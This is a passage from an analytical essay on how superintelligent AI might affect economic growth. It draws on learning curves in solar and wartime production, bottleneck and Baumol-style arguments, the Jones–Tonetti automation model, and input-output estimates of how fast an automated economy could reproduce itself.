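That seems to count against Besiroglu's view, but much depends on how learning by doing is defined. Kavlak and colleagues included only small improvements that came from repeating routine production. They counted anything that needed an experimental production line as research. They also allow that routine production may have contributed to larger wafers and silicon savings. If it accounted for all of both improvements, its share would rise to about a third. Patel noticed the same ambiguity when he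 considered AIs that replaced the process engineers at TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, and found ways to get more good chips out of each wafer. He would call their work research, though it takes place in a working factory.

Much of the research also depended on sales. Kavlak and colleagues estimate that policies to enlarge the market, such as guaranteed prices for solar electricity, accounted for about 60 percent of the cost decline, because they paid for bigger factories, more production and private research. The estimate rests on a rough assumption that companies did half of the research and were as good at it as public laboratories. If private research achieved nothing, which is unlikely, the figure would still be close to a third.

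A superintelligence studying the solar industry in 1980 could probably have worked out the benefit of anti-reflective coatings and textured surfaces from optics, and it would have known that thinner wafers save silicon. It would have had more trouble predicting how thin a wafer could get before too many broke in the saw. Building large factories took money and customers, not discoveries. In the cost equation, the cost of labour, electricity and machinery per module is proportional to $K^{-0.27}$, where $K$ is the size of the factory, so a factory ten times as large makes them 46 percent cheaper. Besiroglu's remark is therefore probably too strong about the sketch, but it is more convincing about making the panel for a dollar a watt.

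In *Nature of innovations affecting photovoltaic system costs*, Kavlak, Klemun and colleagues (2025), including some of the same researchers, searched the literature and asked industry experts which innovations had made solar systems cheaper since 1970. They identified 81, many of which came from other industries, above all semiconductors and electronics. One was the Czochralski method, which grows a single large crystal by slowly pulling a seed crystal out of molten silicon. The list isn't complete and doesn't measure how much each innovation contributed, but it supports Erdil's point that a technology often has to wait for progress elsewhere. His example was the aeroplane, which became practical after better smelting had made metal easier to work with. According to the 2018 study, at most 23 percent of the fall in module costs came from outside the solar industry.

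In *How Did Solar Cells Get So Cheap?* (Green, 2019), the solar researcher Martin Green argues that this kind of accounting overlooks chance combinations of people and events, without which solar power would probably still be expensive. If he is right, the shares in the table describe what happened but don't explain why it happened when it did. Even so, progress from AI may not be slow, because a technology that depended on luck could have arrived earlier if more people had been looking for it.

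Better installation reduced the cost of solar systems much less than better hardware did. MIT News reports that soft technology, such as system design and supply chain management, contributed only 10 to 15 percent of the cost decline of whole systems. Hardware improvements come built into each new panel, but local crews have to learn better installation methods one after another.

### Does experience cause the fall in cost?

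Thompson (2012) recounts in *The Relationship between Unit Cost and Cumulative Quantity* that Wright avoided calling his result a learning curve and offered three explanations for it. Cost and cumulative production could move together for other reasons. Lower prices attract more buyers, so falling costs may cause the extra production. Costs may also fall because of progress elsewhere that would have happened anyway.

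The best-known case of learning by doing is the Liberty ships, cargo vessels that American yards built to a standard design during the Second World War. The first took about 240 days to build, and the average later fell to about 40. Economists attributed most of the rise in labour productivity to learning until Thompson (2001), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, found investment data in the yards' records at the US National Archives that earlier researchers hadn't had. Including these data changed the estimated rate of learning considerably. The yards had been adding equipment all along, so some of the gain credited to learning came from new capital. Some of the productivity gain also came at the expense of quality, a real concern because the welded hulls of some Liberty ships cracked.

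Thompson's result means that part of the limit attributed to experience is instead a limit on equipment. This may make little difference to a human economy in peacetime, but an economy that can build equipment very quickly would benefit.

Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, used World War II to separate the effect of experience from that of time. In most industries production grows exponentially, so the logarithm of cumulative production rises almost linearly with time, and researchers can't separate the two effects statistically. During the war, output rose sharply and then fell with military needs, and price had little influence on it. Ford was making 400 M-20 armoured cars a month by September 1943 and far fewer by the following spring, but the hours of work per car kept falling.

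Lafond and colleagues assumed that unit cost follows

$$c_t = c_0 Z_t^{-b} e^{-at}$$

where $Z_t$ is cumulative production and $a$ is the monthly rate at which cost would fall without any further production. They estimated both effects from three sets of records:

| What they measured | Fall per doubling of experience | Share of the fall explained by time |
|---|---|---|
| Labour hours, 152 series for aircraft, ships and vehicles | 14% | 33% |
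| Unit cost of 523 military products | 4% | 60% |
| Contract prices in seven branches of the army's supply system | 7% | 54% |

The learning estimate based on contract prices narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance when time is included. Overall, Lafond and colleagues conclude that experience and time mattered about equally.

This changes the earlier example. If cumulative production doubles every $D$ years and $a$ is now the yearly rate, the time until cost has fallen tenfold is

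$$\frac{\ln 10}{b \ln 2 / D + a}$$

The data on the 523 products give $b = 0.055$ and $a$ of about 0.05. A tenfold fall then takes about 34 years if experience doubles every two years, and about 19 if it doubles every six months. Producing four times as fast therefore shortens the wait by less than half, rather than by three quarters.

But $a$ can change, because it covers everything that doesn't depend on the product's own history, including ideas from other industries and general improvements in how a country works. If AI sped up those other industries too, $a$ would rise. In the data on labour hours, the part of the fall that came with time was already more than 2 percent a month, far above what is normal in peacetime. So 19 years is probably too pessimistic for an economy where every industry speeds up, but it may be about right for one fast-growing industry in an otherwise ordinary economy.

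The records don't show how experience lowered costs, since research and new equipment tend to increase with production too. Other studies that Lafond and colleagues review give mixed evidence. At Boeing's B-17 bomber plant in Seattle, productivity stopped rising when output was cut, which suggests that the scale of production mattered more than past experience. In the chemical industry, experience was most closely associated with lower costs for products on which the firm had run specific research projects, perhaps because firms study a process more if they expect to use it a lot. Some technologies also improved substantially before there was any commercial production to learn from. Of these findings, this one most supports high expectations for AI in laboratories.

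### Where a factory keeps its knowledge

Steven Levitt, John List and Chad Syverson (2013) studied one car plant, using the manufacturer's records of defects at hundreds of steps in the assembly of nearly 200,000 cars. The records covered about a year after the plant had switched to new models. Defects per car fell by about 70 percent in the first eight weeks.

The plant began with one shift and added another some weeks later. The new shift's cars started out with about as few defects as the first shift's had by then. If only the first workers had held the knowledge, the newcomers should have repeated their mistakes. The steps that caused trouble on one shift also tended to cause trouble on the other. Levitt and his co-authors concluded that workers were an important source of what the plant learned, but that most of the knowledge ended up in its equipment and organisation. For example, once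 somebody has noticed that a door doesn't fit and engineers have adjusted the tool, the next worker doesn't need to know there was a problem.

The shipyards also seem to have kept what they learned. Earlier studies found that they forgot quickly, but Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, used better data and estimated a much lower rate of forgetting, which may well have been zero.

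Tacit knowledge is harder to store. People use it in their work without putting it into words, either because they can't or because they don't realise that it matters. In the early 1970s, the sociologist Harry Collins studied British laboratories that were trying to copy the TEA laser, a new gas laser from Canada. The design had been published, but Collins found no laboratory that had built a working laser from written sources alone. Those that succeeded had been in contact with people who already had one, and even then it often took months. In one design, the wire between a capacitor and an electrode had to be short. Builders who followed the circuit diagram didn't know this, because it showed the connections but not the length of the wire.

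A superintelligence might have guessed the problem with the wire even though the papers didn't mention it, since physicists knew that long wires slow down a rapid discharge. Other tacit knowledge, such as a welder's feel for a good seam, would probably take practice or a great deal of recorded data to acquire.

### What AI could change

People have to learn skills one person at a time. Erdil pointed out that an AI could learn something in one large training run and then use it everywhere. Patel pointed out that a company could copy its best engineer or a whole team, including their tacit knowledge. The copying itself is well established, because every copy of a model has the same learned parameters. Patel gave the example of Tesla, which collects data from its cars over millions of miles, improves the driving software centrally and sends the update to the whole fleet.

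There is also evidence that different robots can learn from each other. In 2023 researchers from 21 institutions pooled recordings from 22 kinds of robot and trained a single model on them. In laboratories that had little data of their own, the model succeeded about 50 percent more often than the methods those laboratories had developed for their own robots. The tasks, such as moving objects around on a table, were much simpler than running a factory.

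Wright's law gives a rough idea of how much factories could cut costs by sharing what they learn. Suppose 100 identical factories have each learned only from their own output. If they pool their experience, each has 100 times as much, which is 6.6 doublings. With a learning rate of 20 percent, costs fall by 77 percent. This drop happens only once, because the pooled experience then grows at the same percentage rate as each factory's own did, and costs fall at the same pace as before. The real gain would be smaller, because factories already learn from each other through suppliers, journals and people who change jobs. The learning rate for solar modules is based on the industry's total production, so it already includes that exchange.

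Still, people share knowledge imperfectly. During the war, the rate at which costs fell differed more between shipyards than between types of ship in the same yard, according to a 1945 study that Lafond and colleagues cite. They take this as a sign that good management matters. If AI managers could bring every yard up to the standard of the best one, that alone would be a large improvement, but whether they could is conjecture. The car plant shows one obstacle. A manager's knowledge can be copied in minutes, but when the knowledge is in a factory's adjusted tools, the factory has to be rebuilt. Intel has long dealt with this by making new chip factories match an existing one down to small details of the equipment, because its engineers can't be sure which details matter.

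Sensors could capture some of what people never write down. Besiroglu argued that an automated firm could collect observations everywhere and analyse them centrally, with far more computing power than a person on the spot. Factories have recorded a lot for years, as the car plant's defect records show. A camera in the Canadian laser laboratory would have recorded the length of the wire, which nobody thought to mention. But it is still conjecture that an AI searching such recordings would pick out the wire from thousands of other differences between a laser that works and one that doesn't. The AI could find out faster by building a few lasers with wires of different lengths.

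Simulation has replaced physical trials for some machines. In 2023 a group at the University of Zurich trained a racing drone mostly in simulation, used a small amount of real flight data to correct the simulator, and won 15 of 25 races against three human champions. Flight is a favourable case, since the physics is well understood and a simulated crash damages nothing. To predict how often thin wafers break, a simulator would need measurements of the tiny flaws in real silicon and of how a saw wears down. It is plausible but unproven that better simulators will let factories skip most of their early mistakes.

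If these changes work, they should raise the learning rate. If it rose from 20 to 30 percent, a tenfold fall in cost would take 6.5 doublings of cumulative production instead of 10.3, which means an 88-fold increase instead of an almost 1,300-fold one. With cumulative production doubling every two years, the wait would drop from 21 years to 13. Keeping the learning rate at 20 percent but doubling cumulative production every six months would save twice as much time.

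## Complementary tasks and the slowest input

Solar panels cost less than a hundredth of what they did in the 1970s, but this didn't make people a hundred times richer, because panels are a small part of what they buy. Superintelligence could make many other things just as cheap, but how much richer people became would depend on what stayed expensive and how much they still needed it. Economists call the things that remain scarce and necessary weak links. The idea goes back to Michael Kremer, who in 1993 named a theory of economic development after the O-rings of the space shuttle Challenger. These rubber seals turned brittle in the cold in 1986, and their failure destroyed the shuttle, however good its other parts were.

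### What unlimited software would be worth

Divide the economy into tasks that AI takes over and tasks that it doesn't. Let $Y_1$ be the output of the tasks AI takes over, $Y_2$ the output of the others, and $s$ the share of spending that goes to the AI tasks today. If every quantity is 1 today, the CES formula becomes

$$Y^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} = s\,Y_1^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + (1-s)\,Y_2^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}$$

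Now let $Y_1$ grow without limit. If $\sigma$ is below 1, its term shrinks to zero, as it did for unlimited thinking on a fixed number of chips. $Y_2$ is still 1, which leaves

$$Y = \left(\frac{1}{1-s}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{1-\sigma}}$$

With $\sigma$ at 0.5, the outer exponent is 1 and output is simply $1/(1-s)$. Making half of the economy infinitely productive doubles output, and doing the same for 90 percent of it multiplies output by 10. The arithmetic is the same as for a drug whose design becomes instant while its trials take as long as before. For other elasticities, output is multiplied by:

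| Share made infinitely productive | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | 1.005 | 1.009 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| 33 percent | 1.11 | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| 50 percent | 1.19 | 1.35 | 2 | 8 |
| 90 percent | 1.8 | 2.7 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 99 percent | 3.2 | 7.2 | 100 | 1,000,000 |

Software makes up about 2 percent of American output, so on these assumptions unlimited free software would make the country at most about 2 percent richer if $\sigma$ is 0.5 or less. Jones and Tonetti use the 33 percent row as a rough stand-in for all cognitive work. They assume that half of what workers receive, which is about two thirds of output, pays for work someone could do at a computer.

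The answer depends heavily on the elasticity $\sigma$. In slides from January 2026, Jones and Tonetti used 0.5, which meant that automating all cognitive work would raise output by 50 percent. By March they had lowered $\sigma$ to 0.3, which cut the gain to under 20 percent. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reports that Jones's journal article from the summer gives a gain of 19 percent even if cognitive work makes up half of all inputs, which matches a $\sigma$ of 0.2.

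The case for a low elasticity comes from studies of how firms respond when labour becomes more expensive relative to machines. One review put the elasticity between capital and labour at about 0.3, while recent papers have found 0.4 to 0.7. Jones and Tonetti treat such figures as an upper limit on $\sigma$ because a firm facing higher wages can also hand more tasks to machines, whereas $\sigma$ describes only how well one task can substitute for another. Their logic is sound, but it gives only an upper limit, and the studies observed modest price changes, not tasks that became free.

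The calculation also assumes that displaced workers stay idle. Output rises further if they move to the remaining tasks, as the human researchers did in the formula for partly automated research. In the example of cognitive work with $\sigma$ at 0.3, the gain would be about 48 percent instead of 19 if the displaced half of the workforce took manual jobs and did them as well as the existing workers. Many of them would be less productive in those jobs, at least at first, so the true gain should be between the two figures.

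### Baumol's cost disease

In the 1960s the economist William Baumol noticed that a string quartet takes as many musicians and as much time to play as it did in Beethoven's day. Wages for musicians have risen anyway, because musicians could otherwise have left for better-paid work in industries where productivity had grown, so concerts have become more expensive compared with factory goods. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, and it affects nursing, teaching and other work that is hard to speed up.

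Take an economy with 100 workers who produce either goods or care, one unit each, and suppose that people always want equal amounts of both. When productivity in goods rises, workers have to move into care to keep the amounts equal:

| Goods per worker | Workers making goods | Workers giving care | Output of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 33 | 67 | 67 |
| 10 | 9 | 91 | 91 |
| without limit | almost none | almost 100 | never above 100 |

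The first doubling of productivity raises output by a third. A further fivefold rise adds about as much again, and after that little is left to gain. Something similar happened in farming, whose share of American workers fell from about 40 percent in 1900 to less than 2 percent now. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2017) applied Baumol's idea to AI and concluded that growth may depend less on what an economy is good at than on "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

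Computers show the same pattern. According to Jones and Tonetti, computing's share of income in American private business rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0 percent, although a chip now holds 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. If computing could easily replace other inputs, its share should have grown as it became cheaper.

But the share fell much less than it would have if computers had kept doing the same jobs. Suppose computing became 100 times cheaper after 2000 and $\sigma$ was 0.5. With a fixed set of uses, its share would have dropped from 4.3 percent to less than half a percent. Presumably people kept finding new uses for computers, which nearly offset the fall in price. The statistics also date from before the heaviest spending on AI data centres.

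### A century and a half at 2 percent

Average income in the United States has grown at the steady rate Clancy pointed to, about 2 percent a year, since 1870. Engines, antibiotics and the internet didn't change that rate for long. In slides for a May 2026 talk, Jones raised the pessimistic possibility that these inventions only kept growth from slowing, and that AI will do the same. Jones also remarks that Americans have 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as in the 1970s but aren't 100 million times as productive, because people still have to decide which matrix to invert or which hypothesis to test.

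The record of 2 percent growth is good evidence against expecting any single impressive technology to raise growth quickly. Computing did not cause an economic explosion after 1970, though someone who had known then how cheap it would become might well have predicted one.

The steady 2 percent growth since 1870 is much weaker evidence about full automation. Electric motors and computers each took over some tasks and left people with the rest, so the record includes no machine that could do them all. Research effort also grew by only a few percent a year in that period, so the steady rate may not hold if effort multiplies within a decade. Growth accelerated before 1870, which shows that the rate can change.

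### How Jones and Tonetti measure automation

In version 0.4 of *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, dated 29 March 2026, Jones and Tonetti model an economy in which either people or machines can do each task. Firms use whichever costs less. As machines improve and wages rise, firms automate more tasks, and in this model they never give an automated task back to people.

When a firm is just about to switch, both options cost the same, so the switch itself gains nothing. The gain comes later, because the task now improves at the machine's pace instead of the person's. This gives a simple formula for productivity growth:

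$$\text{productivity growth} = b + s_K d$$

Here $b$ is the rate at which people get better at their tasks, plus any general improvement in the economy. The machines' lead, $d$, is how much faster machines improve than people do, and $s_K$ is the share of income that goes to capital. In private business from 1950 to 2023, productivity grew by 1.2 percent a year and $s_K$ averaged 0.35.

To separate $b$ from $d$, Jones and Tonetti need the automation rate $x$, which is the share of people's remaining tasks that machines take over each year. When people have fewer tasks left, more workers can do each one, which adds $x/(1-\sigma)$ to the growth of labour productivity. After an adjustment for labour's share of income, labour productivity grew by 2.3 percent a year. With $x$ at 1.7 percent and $\sigma$ at 0.3,

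$$b = 2.3 - \frac{1.7}{0.7} \approx -0.1$$

All the productivity growth then has to come from machines, which must have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. This assumes that firms tend to automate the tasks with the highest labour costs first. Jones and Tonetti defend that assumption with Moravec's paradox, the observation that chess and algebra are easy for machines, while walking and handling objects, which people do without effort, are hard for them.

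No statistical office measures $x$, so Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT to estimate it. Its Deep Research tool listed up to 150 tasks per industry that people could in principle do, and estimated what fraction of each task was automated in different years. For private business, the average rose from 33 percent in 1950 to 81 percent in 2023. Jones and Tonetti call this measurement "heroic", and in version 0.3 they described it as the key weak link in their results. If the true automation rate was half of ChatGPT's figure, the machines' lead shrinks from 3.6 percentage points to 0.1.

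They then ask what would have happened if machines had kept improving after 1950 but had never taken over another task. Because the tasks are complements, machines that kept getting better at the same few tasks would have earned a shrinking share of income. By 2023 capital's share would have been close to zero instead of 42 percent, and further improvements in the machines would have added almost nothing to productivity. Productivity growth would have been 87 percent lower. In agriculture, which already relied more on capital, it would have been 28 percent lower.

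That 87 percent is also sensitive to $\sigma$. It becomes 57 percent with $\sigma$ at 0.1 and 134 percent with $\sigma$ at 0.5, and a loss above 100 percent would mean that productivity had fallen. Version 0.4 gives no figure for a halved automation rate, but in the January slides, halving it cut the loss from 134 to 45 percent. Machines would also have developed differently if nobody could give them new work. So it is reasonable to conclude that extending machines to new tasks mattered a great deal, but the exact percentage means little. This finding also supports the people who expect fast growth, since they expect AI to take over new tasks.

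### Simulated paths

In their projections, Jones and Tonetti add a feedback loop in which research produces ideas, ideas improve machines, machines take over more tasks, and the extra output pays for more research. Machines improve at the rate seen in private business as a whole in the slow case, while in the fast case machines everywhere improve as quickly as in the computer industry.

| | Slow case | Fast case |
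|---|---|---|
| Machines' yearly lead over people | 3.6 points | 9.5 points |
| Growth at the start | 2.0 percent | 4.2 percent |
| Later growth | 2.5 percent in 2075 | over 6 percent in 2030, nearly 10 percent in 2040 |
| Income by about 2060 | 13 percent higher than with steady growth | infinite, unless some essential tasks always need people |

In the May slides, which use newer numbers, the fast case reaches 13 percent growth by 2040, but automation still takes decades to remove the weak links. The fast case starts in 2020 at more than twice the growth rate the United States has had, so it is not a forecast from today's position.

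Long-run growth depends on whether people keep any essential tasks. If machines eventually take over all of them, growth explodes, but if people permanently keep 3 percent, growth eventually falls to 0.5 percent a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people improve. In the slow case, these two futures look almost identical for the next 75 years, so people couldn't tell early on from growth statistics alone which one was coming.

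A single number, $\Phi$, measures the strength of the feedback loop. Above 1, growth explodes even if the population stays constant. It is 0.95 in the slow case and 2.06 in the fast one. Jones and Tonetti also give an approximation, which in percent is

$$\Phi \approx \frac{0.5 + x/(1-\sigma)}{3}$$

With $\sigma$ at 0.3, an automation rate of 1.7 percent makes $\Phi$ about 0.98, and a rate of 1.8 percent makes it 1.02. ChatGPT's estimate is far too uncertain to show which side of the threshold the economy is on. This matters less for the next few decades, because a loop only slightly above the threshold builds up very slowly. The January version had $\Phi$ at 1.40, and its projected income in 2060 was still only 19 percent above the path of steady growth. Growth would therefore pick up slowly even if $\Phi$ were much higher, but not if machines took over tasks much faster.

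### Acemoglu's estimate

The economist Daron Acemoglu had published a much lower figure in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He estimated that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the following decade. AI could affect about 20 percent of tasks, he reasoned, and automating 23 percent of those would pay off within ten years, at an average cost saving of about 14 percent:

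$$0.199 \times 0.23 \times 0.144 \approx 0.0066$$

Acemoglu's estimate is less than 0.7 percent over the whole decade. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of the numbers he used in the same year. According to Jones and Tonetti, Aghion and Bunel's own estimate was 0.7 percentage points a year, about ten times as much.

Neither estimate is about superintelligence. Acemoglu's cost savings came from experiments in which early chatbots helped people write or answer customers, and his method leaves out any effect of AI on research. His figure is best read as an estimate of what the AI of 2024 would be worth if it spread at an ordinary pace.

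### The pace of automation

Peter McCluskey, who blogs as Bayesian Investor, wrote a critique in July 2026 after hearing Jones speak. He expects growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, and thinks almost all of his disagreement with Jones is about when robots will be able to do general physical work as well as a typical person. McCluskey expects this around 2030, and reads Jones's slow case as implying the 2040s or later.

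McCluskey argues that AI passed a threshold about a decade ago, when systems began to use what they learned on one task to do others. Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much of an effect. Jones and Tonetti suggest that people may keep some tasks for decades, such as calming a patient with dementia at night, rewiring an old building, running a kindergarten class or negotiating a delicate deal. McCluskey predicts that by about 2030 AI will be more productive than people at any of these tasks that growth requires.

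He is right that a trend from past machines may not apply to a machine that can learn almost any job. But most of his evidence, especially METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete, is about cognitive work. He simply asserts that the trend carries over to physical tasks, and cites two robot-learning projects as signs that better software can make up for clumsy hardware. He also says that $\sigma$ stops mattering once people are no longer the slowest input, which is true of the elasticity between people's tasks and machines' tasks. But he expects other inputs, such as energy, to become limits after 2030, and their effect will depend on how easily the economy can use less of them.

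Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, points out that in the model a new idea improves all the machines' tasks by the same proportion. In practice, a task that holds everything else back pays very well, so companies would direct their research at it. Coey adds that the model has no digital workers whose number can grow with investment, and no separate loop in which AI improves AI. Adding these three features to the model would speed up growth. Coey concedes that "it takes a model to beat a model", and nobody has yet measured how much faster growth would be.

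### How England stopped depending on land

An economy can also reorganise to need less of a scarce input. Baumol's quartet still takes four musicians, but recordings let millions of people hear them without a concert.

The largest example is land. Until about 1600, English wages rose only when the population fell, because fewer people then shared the same fields. Between 1750 and 1800 the population grew by about 45 percent, which in the Middle Ages would have cut wages by more than a quarter. This time wages stagnated, and land rents barely rose. After 1800 wages grew more in 60 years than in the previous 200. In *When Did Growth Begin?*, Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025) attribute much of the faster growth in output during the Industrial Revolution to the falling importance of land in production.

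Coal was probably a large part of the reason for it, since it supplied heat and power without woodland for fuel or pasture for horses. The economy grew in ways that needed less land, even though land didn't become more plentiful. An economist who had correctly measured in 1700 how much land had limited growth until then would have been badly wrong to expect the same limit over the next two centuries. Estimates of $\sigma$ from today's economy could go out of date in the same way.

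The comparison also gives reasons to doubt a rapid speedup. Productivity had been rising for about two centuries before growth took off, and even then the economy grew by only a few percent a year. Labour also has far more varied uses than farmland did, so a single invention like the steam engine may not be enough to replace it. Superintelligence would have to replace labour in thousands of occupations, though one general-purpose robot might be able to do the work in many of them.

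### How large the last bottleneck has to be

Erdil and Besiroglu complain that arguments about bottlenecks lack numbers. This is only partly true of Jones and Tonetti, who give more numbers than most. But they assume that people keep 3 percent of tasks forever, and they chose that figure only to illustrate a possibility.

A rough calculation shows how large a bottleneck would have to be to prevent ten years of 30 percent annual growth, which would multiply output by about 14. Suppose that people do all the work at the start, that machines can then do unlimited amounts of the tasks they take over, and that $\sigma$ is 0.3. If every displaced worker moves to the remaining tasks and does them well, output rises 14-fold once machines do 84 percent of the work. If displaced workers do nothing, machines have to do 99.8 percent. How well people can change jobs therefore matters about as much as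 whether machines can do the last few tasks.

A task that people keep doing holds back the rest of the economy only if other production depends on it. Spectators may always prefer human athletes, but steel production doesn't depend on sport. Electricians would be a much more serious bottleneck if they had to connect every new factory, because the factories couldn't open without them.

Many economists expect such bottlenecks to last. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, surveyed economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and the public about a scenario in which AI surpasses people at many cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, and robots can do every task in an autonomous factory. Economists gave this scenario a 14 percent chance on average, and their median forecast was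 that growth would be 3.5 percent a year even if it happened. The American economy would then be 25 percent larger in 2050 than under their usual forecast of 2.5 percent annual growth.

The economists' low forecasts don't come mainly from doubts about AI's abilities. Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026) notes that disagreement about those abilities accounts for only 5.2 percent of the variance in the forecasts, and that most of the rest concerns what highly capable AI would do to the economy. In the rapid scenario, the experts expected 55 percent of adults to be in the labour force in 2050, compared with 62 percent now, and attributed only about half of that decline to AI. They evidently picture people still doing a large share of the work two decades after robots could run a factory alone, whereas McCluskey expects robots to replace people soon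 after they become able to. If he is right, labour's share of income, which has barely declined so far in the 2020s, should fall steeply in the 2030s.

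## How fast machines could reproduce themselves

If robots and AI could do every job, an economy could build workers as well as machines. The limit on growth would then be how quickly factories, mines and robots could produce more of themselves. The highest growth forecasts depend more on being able to build workers than on brilliant inventions.

### Workers as a product

Today an economy can build as many machines as it likes, but it can't build people to run them. If output responds to capital with an exponent of 0.35, capital's average share of income since 1950, ten times as much capital with the same workforce multiplies output by only

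$$10^{0.35} \approx 2.2$$

Ten times the capital with ten times the workers, human or machine, multiplies output by ten.

This difference grows as investment continues. In 2019 the United States produced about $20 trillion of output with $70 trillion of capital, or 29 cents a year per dollar of capital. With ten times the capital and no extra workers, that would drop to about 6 cents. If buildings and machines lost 5 percent of their value each year, replacing that loss would take more than three quarters of the country's output. But if the number of workers grew along with the capital, each dollar would still yield 29 cents, and investment would pay as well as before.

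Erdil and Besiroglu think AI differs from earlier inventions such as electricity and computers mainly because it makes it possible to build workers. They wouldn't expect explosive growth from cheap fusion power, because it wouldn't add workers. The economists Trammell and Korinek similarly conclude that fully automating production would be enough to raise growth dramatically, whereas automating research alone might not be.

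### Two simple models

The economist Robin Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001), made an early estimate of how fast such an economy would grow. At first, computers in his model do only the few jobs that suit them best, which makes human work more valuable and raises wages. Once they are cheap enough to do most jobs, wages fall along with computer prices. The steady growth rate is

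$$g = \frac{g_A + \alpha n + \gamma p}{1 - \beta - \gamma}$$

Here $g_A$ is the growth of general technology (1 percent a year), $n$ is population growth (1.5 percent), and $p$ is the rate at which computer prices fall (35 percent, which halves them every two years). The weights in production are $\alpha$ = 0.25 for human labour, $\beta$ = 0.5 for ordinary capital and $\gamma$ = 0.02 for computers. With these values, the economy grows 4.3 percent a year. When computers can replace people, labour's weight moves to computers, so $\alpha$ drops to 0 and $\gamma$ rises to 0.27. Growth then rises to 45 percent a year, and the economy doubles every 18 months. If human labour keeps a weight of 0.05, perhaps because customers want a human to serve them, the economy doubles every 27 months.

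Falling computer prices cause nearly all of this jump. With $p$ set to zero, the automated economy grows by only 4.3 percent a year, because Hanson, who wanted a conservative estimate, assumed that doubling every input less than doubles output. He also assumed, generously, that new capital is ready for use at once and never wears out.

Erdil and Besiroglu don't need falling prices, because in their model doubling labour and capital doubles output. If wear is small, growth is approximately

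$$g \approx 1262 \, s \, c^{-0.7}$$

where $s$ is the share of output that the economy invests and $c$ is the cost in dollars of an AI that replaces one worker. At the $15,000 mentioned earlier, this comes to about $1.5s$, or 30 percent if the economy invests a fifth of its output. If the AI cost ten times as much, the same investment would yield only 6 percent. If AI hardware and other capital lost 30 percent of their value each year, the economy would have to invest two fifths of its output to keep growing by 30 percent.

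Erdil and Besiroglu's result also depends on how well cheap AI workers can substitute for equipment. In 2019 there was about $390,000 of capital for each American worker. On the path they calculate, each AI worker has about $6,400 of other capital, one sixtieth as much, and still produces nearly a third of what an American worker does now. Their formula allows this because its elasticity of substitution is 1. If each AI worker needed as much capital as a person uses today, investing a fifth of output would yield growth of about 5.5 percent. That figure is too low, since much of today's capital consists of homes and other things robots don't need. A good estimate requires knowing what capital each industry uses.

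### A growth rate from purchase records

Damon Binder, a physicist by training who works at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, uses input-output tables in *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026). These official records show how much each industry buys from every other. Binder notes that Wassily Leontief, who developed the method, used such tables in 1945 to project US steel demand in 1950 and came within a couple of percentage points.

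Binder's tables cover 398 American industries in 2017. He combines them with statistics on how much equipment and how many buildings each industry has, how fast these wear out, and how many hours a week factories run. He adds the roads, water systems and public power utilities that industry relies on, which raises the total capital from $27 trillion to $34 trillion.

The principle is easiest to see in an invented economy with only one industry, which makes machines. Suppose that producing $1 of output a year uses up 45 cents of materials, takes 80 cents of capital, and wears out 7 cents of that capital. If the industry reinvests everything that is left, its capital grows at a yearly rate of

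$$g = \frac{1 - 0.45 - 0.07}{0.80} = 0.6$$

With many industries, a similar balance has to hold for each product:

$$x = Ax + Dx + gBx$$

The list $x$ gives each industry's output. $A$ shows what each industry uses up, $D$ shows what it needs to replace worn-out capital, and $B$ shows how much capital it needs for each dollar of yearly output. The largest growth rate $g$ that all industries can sustain together with these production methods is the maximum self-reproduction rate, also called the von Neumann growth rate.

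Each rate $g$ corresponds to a particular mix of industries. At the maximum rate, machinery rises from 1 to 17 percent of output, construction from 5 to 20 percent, and basic metals from 0.6 to 7 percent. Restaurants disappear because they aren't needed to make machines. Today's economy is far from this mix and would need several years to approach it.

Binder doesn't convert his results into GDP, because prices would change too much. A rate of 0.6 is the growth rate of physical production, which isn't quite the same as explosive growth in the official statistics.

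He repeated the calculation for 18 rich countries, using coarser data with 45 industries. Without Ireland and the United Kingdom, whose figures he considers unreliable, the rates ran from 0.39 a year in Germany to 0.68 in France, so the result isn't peculiar to American industry. The rate for the United States was 0.54 with these data, compared with 0.61 in the detailed version.

### Paying for robots, mines and waiting

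Binder starts with workers who cost nothing and then adds one correction at a time. This table gives the growth rate per year after each correction:

| Corrections so far | Current plant use | Full use of existing shifts | Emergency running | Every hour of the week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None: labour is free | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 1.38 |
| Robots and computing cost money | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
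| Extraction needs twice the capital | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| New capital takes time to build | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| Households consume part of the output | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.57 |

Emergency running means round-the-clock operation, as in wartime, with normal stops for maintenance. In the last column, machines never stop. Robots could do maintenance faster than people, but furnaces would still have to cool, so Binder expects an automated economy to fall between these two columns. That gives a growth rate of 0.59 to 0.95 a year before subtracting household consumption, or a doubling time of 9 to 14 months.

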